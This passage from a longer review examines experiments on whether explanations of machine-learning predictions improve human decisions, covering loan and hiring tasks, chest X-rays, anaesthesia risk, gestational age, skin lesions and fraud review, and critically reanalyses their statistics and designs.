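These figures cover only cases in which the model was right, so they could reflect a greater readiness to agree with it in general. Ruling this out requires knowing how often people followed wrong predictions, which Cau and Spano report only for those made with low confidence. In the loan task, two of the three wrong predictions were made with high confidence, and people are most likely to follow those.

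The reanalysis also left out people who saw a prediction without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation helped. The loan experiment, with 288 participants, did include a prediction-only condition, along with one without AI and four with different types of explanation. Cau and Spano had expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but it had no significant advantage at the strict threshold they had set. Their coefficient for SHAP also appears to compare it with no AI, not with the prediction alone. In the hiring experiment, they found no significant differences between types of explanation in accuracy or over-reliance.

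### What the "model-centric" groups saw

In the loan task, the model-centric explanation was an if-then rule produced by Anchors, which came last for comprehension in Kaufman and colleagues' loan experiment. Anchors starts from one case and searches for a few conditions that are enough to make the model's prediction very likely. An invented example is "if the applicant has a good credit history and earns more than 4,000 a month, the model approves the loan." The display also gave the rule's precision (how often the model makes the same prediction when the conditions hold) and its coverage (the share of cases that meet the conditions).

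Such a rule can also apply to other applicants, but it is still a local explanation. Cau and Spano describe it as the rule "for the current loan request", and a different applicant could get a different rule. The loan task therefore compared two local explanations, one with a number for every input and one with a short list of conditions. People may have done better with the numbers because the numbers covered every input or because they were easier to read.

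The hiring task does not cleanly compare local and global explanations either. The reanalysis describes its second group as having global explanations, such as sets of rules for the whole model, but none of the original experiment's four conditions gave purely global explanations of the model. The conditions were local explanations, statistics about the training data, a mixture of local and global explanations of the model, and a hybrid of data and model explanations. Participants also had to request the explanations, so some may have made decisions without looking at them.

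The sample sizes are also doubtful, because Cau and Spano may have swapped them. They give 146 participants for the loan task and 96 for hiring, but the original loan experiment had about 48 people in each condition, so two conditions would provide about 96. The paper also reports 472 decisions, which is close to the 480 that 96 people would make with five correct predictions per person, and well below the 730 that 146 people would make. A swap would not affect the odds ratio.

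### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is the personality trait of seeking out and enjoying mental effort. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire, which here asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well each of six statements described them. One might expect people who enjoy thinking to study an explanation and notice when the model is wrong, and others to accept the prediction without examining the explanation.

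The reanalysis suggests the opposite. Cau and Spano counted how often people copied the model's answer when the model was wrong and unsure. With local explanations, people with a low need for cognition copied it less often and people with a high need for cognition copied it more often. Cau and Spano suggest that the first group benefited from concrete reasons, while the second thought harder about the explanation and convinced themselves it was right.

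The percentages in the text do not match the coefficients in the paper's own table. In a logistic model, the coefficients for a group add up to a number x, and the predicted rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

For people with a low need for cognition who see a model-centric explanation, the log-odds are 1.44, a probability of 81 per cent. A local explanation lowers the log-odds by 0.94 to 0.50, a probability of 62 per cent. The paper's text gives 28 and 11 per cent.

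| Need for cognition | Explanation | Copied the wrong answer, according to the text | According to the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

Both sets of figures show the same crossover but very different levels of over-reliance. The coefficients apply to the hiring task. The loan task's rates could be close to those in the text if people copied the model much less often in that task, but readers cannot check this because the table has no coefficient for the task.

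The evidence for the crossover is weak on either reading, because it rests on only 133 decisions. Those from the loan task all concern one application, the only one on which the model was both wrong and uncertain, which it wrongly recommended approving. The difference between the two personality groups was just significant (p = 0.041), and given its standard error, the ratio between the two effects could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 25. The reduction among people with a low need for cognition was not significant by itself. The paper also describes the trait in three ways, as a split at the median, a standardised score and "binary NFC tails", and with so few decisions, the choice among them could change the result.

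In their loan experiment, Cau and Spano found that need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy or to how difficult people found the task. The earlier research they review is mixed. In one experiment on music playlists, explanations raised the confidence of people with a low need for cognition and lowered it among the others, but a follow-up by the same team found that the trait had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. In a nutrition task, people with a high need for cognition did better overall. Cau and Spano suspected that such differences appear mainly when people have to ask for an explanation or commit to an answer first. In their hiring experiment, people had to ask for explanations, but the trait still made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance.

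Cau and Spano nevertheless suggest that designers might emphasise local explanations for one personality type and withhold them from the other when the model is unsure. Employers would need much better evidence before giving operators different screens based on a questionnaire.

### Boxes and prototypes on chest X-rays

In 2022, 220 doctors in the United States took part in a randomised experiment on reading chest X-rays. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients with advice supposedly from an AI. The researchers had actually prepared the advice, and they made it wrong for two of the eight patients.

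One group of doctors saw a local explanation, a box drawn around the part of the image that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The other group saw what the researchers called a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
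|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Incorrect | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| All | 75.7% | 70.7% |

The boxes had a statistically significant advantage when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, they had a small disadvantage that was not statistically significant, but there were too few such cases to rule out real harm. Doctors also spent about a sixth less time considering the advice when it came with boxes.

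The advice was correct in about 75 per cent of cases. The last row shows that doctors with boxes were about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted all of it, and doctors with typical X-rays were less accurate than that. When the advice was wrong, both groups made the right diagnosis in only about a quarter of cases. Neither explanation did much to help them catch the mistakes, but nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either one improved or worsened their accuracy.

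The results for specialists and non-specialists also depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists significantly more than typical X-rays did only if that confidence was high, and had the same advantage for radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggest that non-specialists were swayed by high-confidence advice with a box, and that specialists distrusted low-confidence advice with a typical X-ray. But high-confidence advice also came with tighter boxes and more classic examples, and the doctors may have been responding to those.

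The researchers also measured "simple trust", their term for how quickly a doctor agrees with the advice. It was higher with boxes, even when the advice was wrong, and they warn that boxes could encourage over-reliance. But the measure combines agreement with speed, so a doctor who accepts the advice after 16 seconds scores higher than one who accepts it after 20, even if the second doctor needed the extra time only to look at another image. The accuracy figures test over-reliance more directly, and they show no clear difference.

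Like the loan task, this experiment is a flawed test of scope, because a box and a typical X-ray also differ in form, and only the box shows a doctor where to look. That probably matters most for small abnormalities. With correct advice, the largest gains from boxes were for a broken rib (from 46 to 64 per cent correct) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (from 80 to 97 per cent). Without those two cases, the overall gain shrinks from 7.5 points to under 4. The typical X-ray also depended on the diagnosis suggested for that patient, so it was not a summary of the whole model. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good system, and a real model might highlight the wrong area.

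### An earlier experiment on revised predictions

Burkart, Robert and Huber's *Are you sure?* (2020) included the group that the X-ray experiment and the reanalysis lacked. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer institutes and the University of Stuttgart, asked 80 people online to predict the final grades of five Portuguese school students on a scale from 0 to 20. Participants made an estimate, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their estimate.

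Twenty people saw only the prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Another 20 also saw a local explanation from LIME. A third group saw a "global" explanation, which showed three representative students and the reasons for the predictions about them. The last group used a linear regression, a simpler and less accurate model, and saw which characteristics generally raised or lowered its predictions.

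| What people saw | Average error before advice | Average error after advice | Average weight of advice (1 = moved all the way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, prediction only | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Random forest, local explanation | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, three example students | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |
| Linear regression, general effects | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |

The effects of local and global explanations did not differ significantly. People with local explanations made smaller final errors than people with the prediction only, but the p-value of 0.038 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.076. The local group had also started with slightly smaller errors. It improved on its first estimates by half a grade point more than the prediction-only group did.

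That improvement could have come simply from people following the model's advice more, without understanding anything about the model. The random forest's average error was 2.9 points, less than half the participants' own, so anyone who moved further towards its estimates would usually do better. Suppose someone's estimate is 6 points too high and the model's is 3 points too high. Moving 0.42 of the way to the model's estimate leaves an error of about 4.7 points, and moving 0.56 of the way leaves about 4.3.

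The linear regression results show the danger in this. Each group had been told how accurate its model was, and the regression was the less accurate one, with an average error of 4.6 points. Yet people who saw its general effects moved towards its predictions at least as far as the other groups moved towards the better model's. Nobody saw the regression's prediction without an explanation, so Burkart and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model.

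### Explanation dashboards

Explanation dashboards offer both kinds of explanation in one program. One panel ranks the inputs for the whole model, and another shows how much each input contributed to the prediction for a selected case. The panels resemble the overview and detail screens of a control room, except that the overview summarises the model instead of the plant. The user has to know which panel to use for a given question.

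*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a dashboard of this kind with a chat assistant that gave access to the same heart disease model and explanation methods. Participants with healthcare backgrounds answered six questions with each. Everyone could find a patient's prediction and say what would happen if one measurement changed.

When asked which input had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five participants with the assistant named the top contributor for that patient, while all five with the dashboard named the input that ranked first for the model as a whole. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the dashboard did not make clear which panel applied to an individual patient, whereas the assistant limited its answer to that patient.

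Two participants may instead have been looking at the correct panel and misreading its first row. Both mentioned the "average of population", which is the base value of a SHAP chart, and one asked whether that was the right answer. The dashboard and the assistant also showed different patients, and the paper does not name the largest contributor for the dashboard's patient. If that contributor was also the input that ranked first overall, the participants were right.

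Five people are too few to settle this. If the two interfaces were equally clear and four participants answered differently on them, all four would differ in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded half because their answers showed signs of AI use or other dishonest participation. They ran no statistical tests and describe the study as exploratory. The study is mainly useful for finding problems that a designer can fix. For example, one participant thought that the language model running the chat was the model predicting heart disease. Participants rated the assistant as easier to use but trusted the two interfaces about equally, and all three who gave interviews wanted the two combined.

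A second small study compared showing people explanations one after another with showing them all together. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Two were global. One ranks the inputs by how much the model's performance falls when each input's values are shuffled, and the other plots how the prediction changes with one input. The third was a local SHAP explanation. Ten people generated and studied the explanations in sequence, and ten worked with all three at once. Half of each group were experts in machine learning.

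Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, but with ten people in each, only a very large difference could have been significant. The test compares every person in one group with every person in the other, which makes 100 pairs, and one group has to be more satisfied in at least 77 of them for the result to be significant at the usual level. The actual split was 62 to 38, which is compatible with no difference or with a fairly large one.

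Abarca and colleagues also report that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that they could predict the model. But everyone in the study saw explanations, so there was no baseline for measuring an improvement. Neither dashboard study asked people to make decisions with the model's help, so neither measured operator performance.

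## Clinicians given a prediction, then its explanation

In several experiments, clinicians judged the risk of a complication, the length of a pregnancy or the nature of a skin problem, with and without a model's predictions. The patient monitors described earlier did not provide predictions. The predictions usually made clinicians more accurate. The two main experiments that also measured the effect of adding an explanation found no significant further gain for clinicians, although both could have missed a modest one.

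### Prescience and its display of risk factors

Prescience is an early system for explaining individual predictions to anaesthetists. It estimates the risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood that can harm the heart and brain. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues presented it in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018), a year after Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. They trained and tested the model on records of about 53,000 procedures at two hospitals.

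Before an operation, the model estimates the risk of hypoxaemia at any point during it. During the operation, it uses 3,905 inputs to estimate the risk for the next five minutes. Several of these inputs can summarise the same measurement over different periods, so the display combines them into one factor, such as "tidal volume" (the amount of gas the patient exhales in each breath).

The display gives the risk as a multiple of the typical odds and lists the factors that contributed most, in purple if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. A more detailed version puts all the factors in a single bar, much like a force plot, and shows how the bar changes over the operation. In one recorded case the predicted risk jumped, and the chart attributed most of the jump to a fall in tidal volume. The patient's oxygen level dropped soon afterwards. The chart would have given an anaesthetist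 a reason to check the patient's breathing, which a risk score alone would not have.

In the example that Lundberg and colleagues use to introduce the display, a patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the typical odds:

| Factor | Multiplies the odds by | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pulse | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Low tidal volume | 1.4 | +0.34 |
| High body mass index | 1.9 | +0.64 |
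| All other factors | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| Together | 2.4 | +0.87 |

The middle column multiplies (0.75 × 1.4 × 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.39), whereas SHAP contributions have to add up. Logarithms connect the two, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Prescience calculates its SHAP values for the logarithm of the odds, where p is the probability of hypoxaemia:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

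Raising e to the power of each side turns the sum into a product:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\phi_0} \times e^{\phi_1} \times \dots \times e^{\phi_M}$$

The first term on the right is the typical odds, and each of the others is a factor like those in the table. Adding logarithms of odds works better than adding probabilities because the logarithm of the odds has no upper or lower limit, while a probability cannot go above 1. A factor that always added 30 percentage points to the probability would take a patient at 80 per cent to an impossible 110.

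The display is easy to misread because multiplying the odds by 2.4 does not multiply the probability by 2.4. If the typical risk is 1 per cent, both calculations put the patient's risk at about 2.4 per cent. If the typical risk is 20 per cent, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.6, so the patient's risk is 37.5 per cent, not 48.

### A test without a prediction-only condition

The 2017 preprint of the paper, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, describes how five practising anaesthetists tested Prescience. They used recorded data from real operations to estimate how each patient's risk compared with normal, in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each anaesthetist had Prescience's help with about half of these. Three had it for one half and two for the other, so nobody judged the same case twice.

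The preprint gives these areas under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery, for the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both improvements are large and statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues criticised this test for having no prediction-only condition. An anaesthetist who ignored the reasons and copied the model's predicted risk would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the group did with help. The whole gain could therefore have come from anaesthetists moving their estimates part of the way towards the model's.

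Nothing in the results suggests that the reasons helped anaesthetists recognise wrong predictions, either. If they had, the anaesthetists might have beaten the model by overruling it only when it was wrong. Lundberg and colleagues observe that anaesthetists who moved away from Prescience's estimate were more likely to be wrong than right. The reasons might still have made anaesthetists more willing to use the estimate at all, but confirming that would require a comparison group that saw the estimate alone.

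The cases were also clearer than those in an operating theatre. For the predictions made during surgery, the researchers used only moments when the patient's oxygen saturation had been at least 95 per cent for ten minutes and then either fell to about 92 per cent within five minutes or stayed at 95 or above for another ten. They left out everything in between. About a third of these moments preceded hypoxaemia, a far higher share than anaesthetists normally meet.

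Lundberg and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate to all surgery in the United States. They assume that anaesthetists now anticipate 15 per cent of hypoxaemic events and suggest that Prescience could raise this to 30 per cent, which would mean anticipating 2.4 million more events a year. They also call for trials during live operations.

A later experiment at the same university had the same gap. Palla, Hyland and colleagues (2021), in *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension*, asked nine anaesthetists to estimate the chance that each of 192 patients would have low blood pressure in the recovery room. The anaesthetists estimated first unaided and again after seeing the model's risk score together with its five most influential inputs. The area under the curve for their estimates rose from 0.67 to 0.74, while the model alone scored 0.82. The two teams shared some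 researchers, so the studies are not fully independent.

The anaesthetists in Palla and colleagues' experiment said they doubted the model when its prediction and reasons did not fit their clinical judgement. An explanation should prompt such doubt when the model is wrong. But the model ranked patients better than the anaesthetists did, so they may often have rejected good advice because its reasons looked odd.

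According to a review by Wang, Song and Wang (2026), *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesia, and clinicians have largely not adopted these models at the bedside.

### Estimating gestational age in three stages

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, added the comparison that the anaesthesia experiments lacked. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated gestational age (how far along a pregnancy is) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They first judged 65 images without the model's help. At least a day later they did the task with the model's predictions, and at least a day after that with both predictions and explanations.

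Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. In the experiment they had to judge by eye, which they aren't trained to do. This made the task harder than their usual work and probably left more room for the model to help.

The model gave a range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks. It made its prediction by comparing parts of the image with parts of its training images. The explanation showed the most influential matches and highlighted the matching areas in both images. A clinician could see, for instance, that one area of the skull resembled the same area in a fetus of known age. This is a local explanation, but it uses examples instead of giving each input a number.

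| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Average weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Average time per image | – | 17.2 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

Predictions cut the average error by 7.8 days, which was statistically significant. Adding explanations cut it by a further 1.4 days, which was not (p = 0.6). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians, like the anaesthetists, would have done better by copying its predictions.

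The explanations significantly increased clinicians' confidence, but only by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. They did not significantly change how closely clinicians followed the model, how much they trusted it or how long they took. Trust may have fallen, since average agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, but this change could be due to chance.

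### What ten clinicians can and cannot show

A non-significant result from ten people is weak evidence that explanations have no effect. Nicolson and colleagues compared the last two stages with a test meant for separate groups, although the same people took part in both. They also list how much each clinician's error changed. Comparing each clinician with themselves gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95 per cent interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7. The explanation's true effect could be a benefit more than half as large as the prediction's, or a slight harm.

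Based on the same figures, the experiment would have needed about 80 clinicians to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average improvement of 1.4 days. With ten, it could reliably detect only an improvement of more than four days.

The fixed order of the stages adds another uncertainty, because everyone saw explanations last, after two rounds of practice and some experience of the model's predictions. Practice could have produced the small gain, or boredom could have hidden a larger one. Having half the clinicians repeat the prediction stage instead of seeing explanations would have tested both possibilities. Order is less of a concern for the larger gain from predictions, because the share of estimates within the model's range doubled when clinicians saw the predictions, which practice alone would not explain.

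### Why some clinicians got worse

Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days.

Nicolson and colleagues also report how often five of the clinicians agreed with the model in each stage. The letters here replace the paper's numbers:

| Clinician | Agreement with prediction only | Agreement with explanation added | Change in average error |
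|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 98% | 7.1 days smaller |
| B | 29% | 37% | 7.1 days smaller |
| C | 100% | 100% | 1.1 days smaller |
| D | 100% | 100% | 0.4 days larger |
| E | 97% | 69% | 4.4 days larger |

For four of the five clinicians, the change in error matches the change in how often they agreed with the model. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians. Clinician A began to follow it and improved, while Clinician E followed it less and got worse. Clinicians C and D always agreed with it, so an explanation could hardly change their answers. These four results could have occurred even if nobody used the explanations to tell when the model was wrong. Clinician B is the exception, having improved a lot while agreeing with the model only slightly more often. B said that the explanations had shown where to look in the image, though they were sometimes "completely off".

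Other comments suggest why explanations put some clinicians off. One found that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the image being judged. Clinician E lost interest in the algorithm's predictions and stopped revealing them. None of the ten had used heat maps to analyse images before, so training might remove some of this difficulty.

Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have improved more (a correlation of 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians knew when explanations were helping them. But people who liked the explanations may have followed the model more, which would have reduced their errors whether or not they understood it. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a prescribing experiment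 by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

The researchers' measure of appropriate reliance has a similar problem. They count a response as appropriate if the clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate, or does not move towards it when it is further away. If the true age is 200 days, the clinician says 170 and the model estimates 190, the clinician should move towards the model. With this measure, the researchers don't have to decide how small an error must be for a prediction to count as "correct". But the model was usually more accurate than the clinicians, so a clinician who always moved towards it would score well without telling good predictions from bad. The score was 65.8 per cent with predictions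 alone and 69.2 per cent with explanations, a difference that was not significant.

### Accepting advice about blood transfusions

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether an explanation written in clinical terms works better than a SHAP chart. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a model's advice. They saw the model's result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order, so practice effects are less of a concern than in the gestational-age experiment.

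Doctors accepted the advice more with the clinical interpretation than with either of the other displays. Their acceptance also tended to rise with their trust in the system, their satisfaction with it and how usable they found it. The experiment suggests that doctors respond to reasons they can connect with medical practice, and that a SHAP chart alone may not provide them.

However, its main outcome was acceptance, not whether patients would have received the right amount of blood. A persuasive interpretation could lead a doctor to order blood whether or not the patient needs it.

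### Right and wrong advice about skin lesions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. Their study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, included 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. Each participant saw a model's predictions in one of four forms:

- the prediction and the model's confidence, with no explanation
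- a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction
- similar images with the predicted diagnosis
- a written explanation

One model made the prediction, and then GPT-4V, a general-purpose language model that can analyse images, wrote the explanations. They were therefore arguments for the prediction, not records of how the first model had reached it.

Members of the public decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. Overall, people were right 69.7 per cent of the time alone and 75.8 per cent with the model's help.

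| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people follow the model more without helping them judge it. When the model was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the prediction alone, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

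Written explanations have the best overall result in the table, but only because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction only, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the advantage would disappear for a model that was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. Even in this experiment, the overall advantage of 2.9 points is uncertain, because the published intervals imply a range from about −0.6 to 6.4. A simple average also doesn't reflect that missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor.

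In one case, the model misclassified an atypical mole as a melanoma. The written explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised warning sign of melanoma. Harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, but a person without medical training might not know that. Xu and colleagues report that the language model rarely invented features and more often relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present.

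Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the prediction was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among explanations with low ratings. This suggests that people responded to the form of the explanation at least as much as to its content. However, the researchers did not assign good and poor explanations at random, and the poor ones may have accompanied different kinds of image, so this was not a true placebo test.

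Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians choosing antidepressants also made worse decisions when they saw explanations of wrong predictions, so the problem is not limited to the public.

### Doctors and the same explanations

The primary care doctors had a much harder task than the public. They had to type in as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which came from a set covering 34 skin conditions. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5 per cent of cases. With the model, this rose by 21.5 percentage points.

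DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report on the published study, gives the gain as 25.8 points with the prediction only and 17.7 points with written explanations, a difference that was not significant. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but it is not good evidence that written explanations make doctors less accurate. The result is evidence against a large benefit from written explanations.

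The study's abstract describes experienced doctors as resilient, because they benefited whether or not the model was right. Their low starting accuracy weakens that claim. They began by getting about one case in nine right, so they had little accuracy to lose by following wrong advice, whereas members of the public started at about 70 per cent. Each doctor also saw only two or three wrong predictions, which gives roughly 95 such cases for each form of explanation.

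Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable, and they gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students to examine the effect of training. MIT IMES's summary of the findings, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians, while Columbia DBMI's summary, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says that the persuasive effect weakens sharply with training but does not disappear. The second description fits the abstract better, since both doctors and members of the public did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before making their own diagnosis.

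DHInsights also reports that, with written explanations, the doctors' confidence corresponded more closely to whether they were right, which could help them decide when to refer a patient to a specialist. The study did not test whether they made better referrals. Among the public, written explanations made confidence correspond less closely to whether people were right when the model was wrong.

Experiments with dermatologists have had more favourable results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested a system that gives written reasons and marks the relevant areas of the image. Dermatologists were significantly more confident and trusted the system more than they did a conventional AI. Greater confidence and trust do not show better diagnosis, but a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis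 accuracy* (2025), also reports a gain in accuracy. The explanations follow the way dermatologists reason, and specialists may be better able than the public or primary care doctors to check them against the image. Like the chest X-ray experiment, these studies suggest that the benefit of an explanation depends on its form and on who uses it.

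## Fraud and security analysts reviewing one alert at a time

Fraud and security analysts work through queues of alerts, deciding whether each one is a real threat. A display of the model's reasons for an alert could show them where to look first. Two experiments tested such displays with professional fraud analysts, and their results conflicted on whether the model's score helps. Explanations did not significantly improve decisions over the score alone in either experiment, and they slowed analysts down in the later one.

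### The same analysts with different results

Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, ran the first experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Amarasinghe and colleagues, including four of the same researchers, repeated it in 2022 with several changes. Both teams had the same three analysts review transactions from the same retailer, mainly ones the model was unsure about. They first showed the analysts the data alone, then added the score and finally the six coloured rows of reasons. The reasons came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another method for such models.

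| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Mean time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Mean time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s |

In the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Seeing the model's score made them faster but cut their accuracy to about chance, since half the transactions were fraudulent. Adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues claimed a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues state that the improvement over the score alone was not significant.

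In the 2022 study, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them by 6 to 16 seconds per transaction without improving accuracy. The delay was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, but not for LIME.

### Counting money instead of mistakes

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their revenue measure "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. Lower is better. They set these values for a purchase of v dollars:

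- Approving an honest purchase earns 4v, which is the sale itself plus future purchases worth 3v.
- Declining an honest purchase loses 0.8v. The customer has a 50 per cent chance of not completing the purchase another way (0.5v) and a 10 per cent chance of never coming back (0.1 × 3v).
- Approving a fraud costs 3v, which covers the lost goods, bank charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.
- Blocking a fraud neither earns nor costs anything.

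With these values the measure is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8\,H + 3\,F}{4\,T}$$

where H is the total value of the honest purchases that analysts declined, F is the total value of the frauds they approved, and T is the total value of all honest purchases.

Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad and ignores the size of the purchase. In an invented example, two analysts each review 100 purchases of 100 dollars, 15 of them fraudulent:

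| | Honest purchases declined | Frauds approved | Accuracy | Money lost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 20 | 5 | 75% | $3,100 | 9.1% |
| Lenient analyst | 5 | 11 | 84% | $3,700 | 10.9% |

The lenient analyst makes fewer mistakes but loses more money. LIME had a similar effect in the 2022 experiment, producing both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. The analysts declined fewer honest customers with LIME than with the score alone, but they also caught fewer frauds.

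Some of the values are rough estimates. For example, the researchers could not tell from their data how often a declined customer completes the purchase another way, so they assumed it happens half the time. They recalculated the results with other values, and no combination produced a significant difference between conditions.

### Real, random and irrelevant reasons

The table below adds the two placebo conditions from 2022. The last column gives an estimate of the analysts' own reviewing time, without the ten-minute penalty for each escalated case. For example, when analysts saw only the data, they escalated 5.9 per cent of cases, which added 0.059 × 600 = 35.4 seconds to the mean time per case.

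| What analysts saw | Regret | Frauds caught | Honest purchases declined | Cases escalated | Mean time | Mean without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 43.8 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38.1 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48.1 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 48.8 s |
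| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42.1 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49.1 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 52.6 s |

Analysts lost no more money with random features than with real explanations, and their accuracy was about the same (82.7 per cent). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the content of the explanations helped. Analysts rated the information as much poorer when the features were random and felt less sure of their decisions, but they did not escalate more cases.

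The last column shows that about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved came from fewer escalations, and only about 6 from faster reviewing. Without the penalty, analysts were slower with most of the explanations, real or placebo, than with the data alone, apparently because six extra rows take several seconds to read whatever they contain.

Analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with random features because they escalated more cases with TreeSHAP. Their own reviewing time was about the same in both conditions. The researchers still took the slower overall time as one reason to suspect that analysts were learning to ignore explanations.

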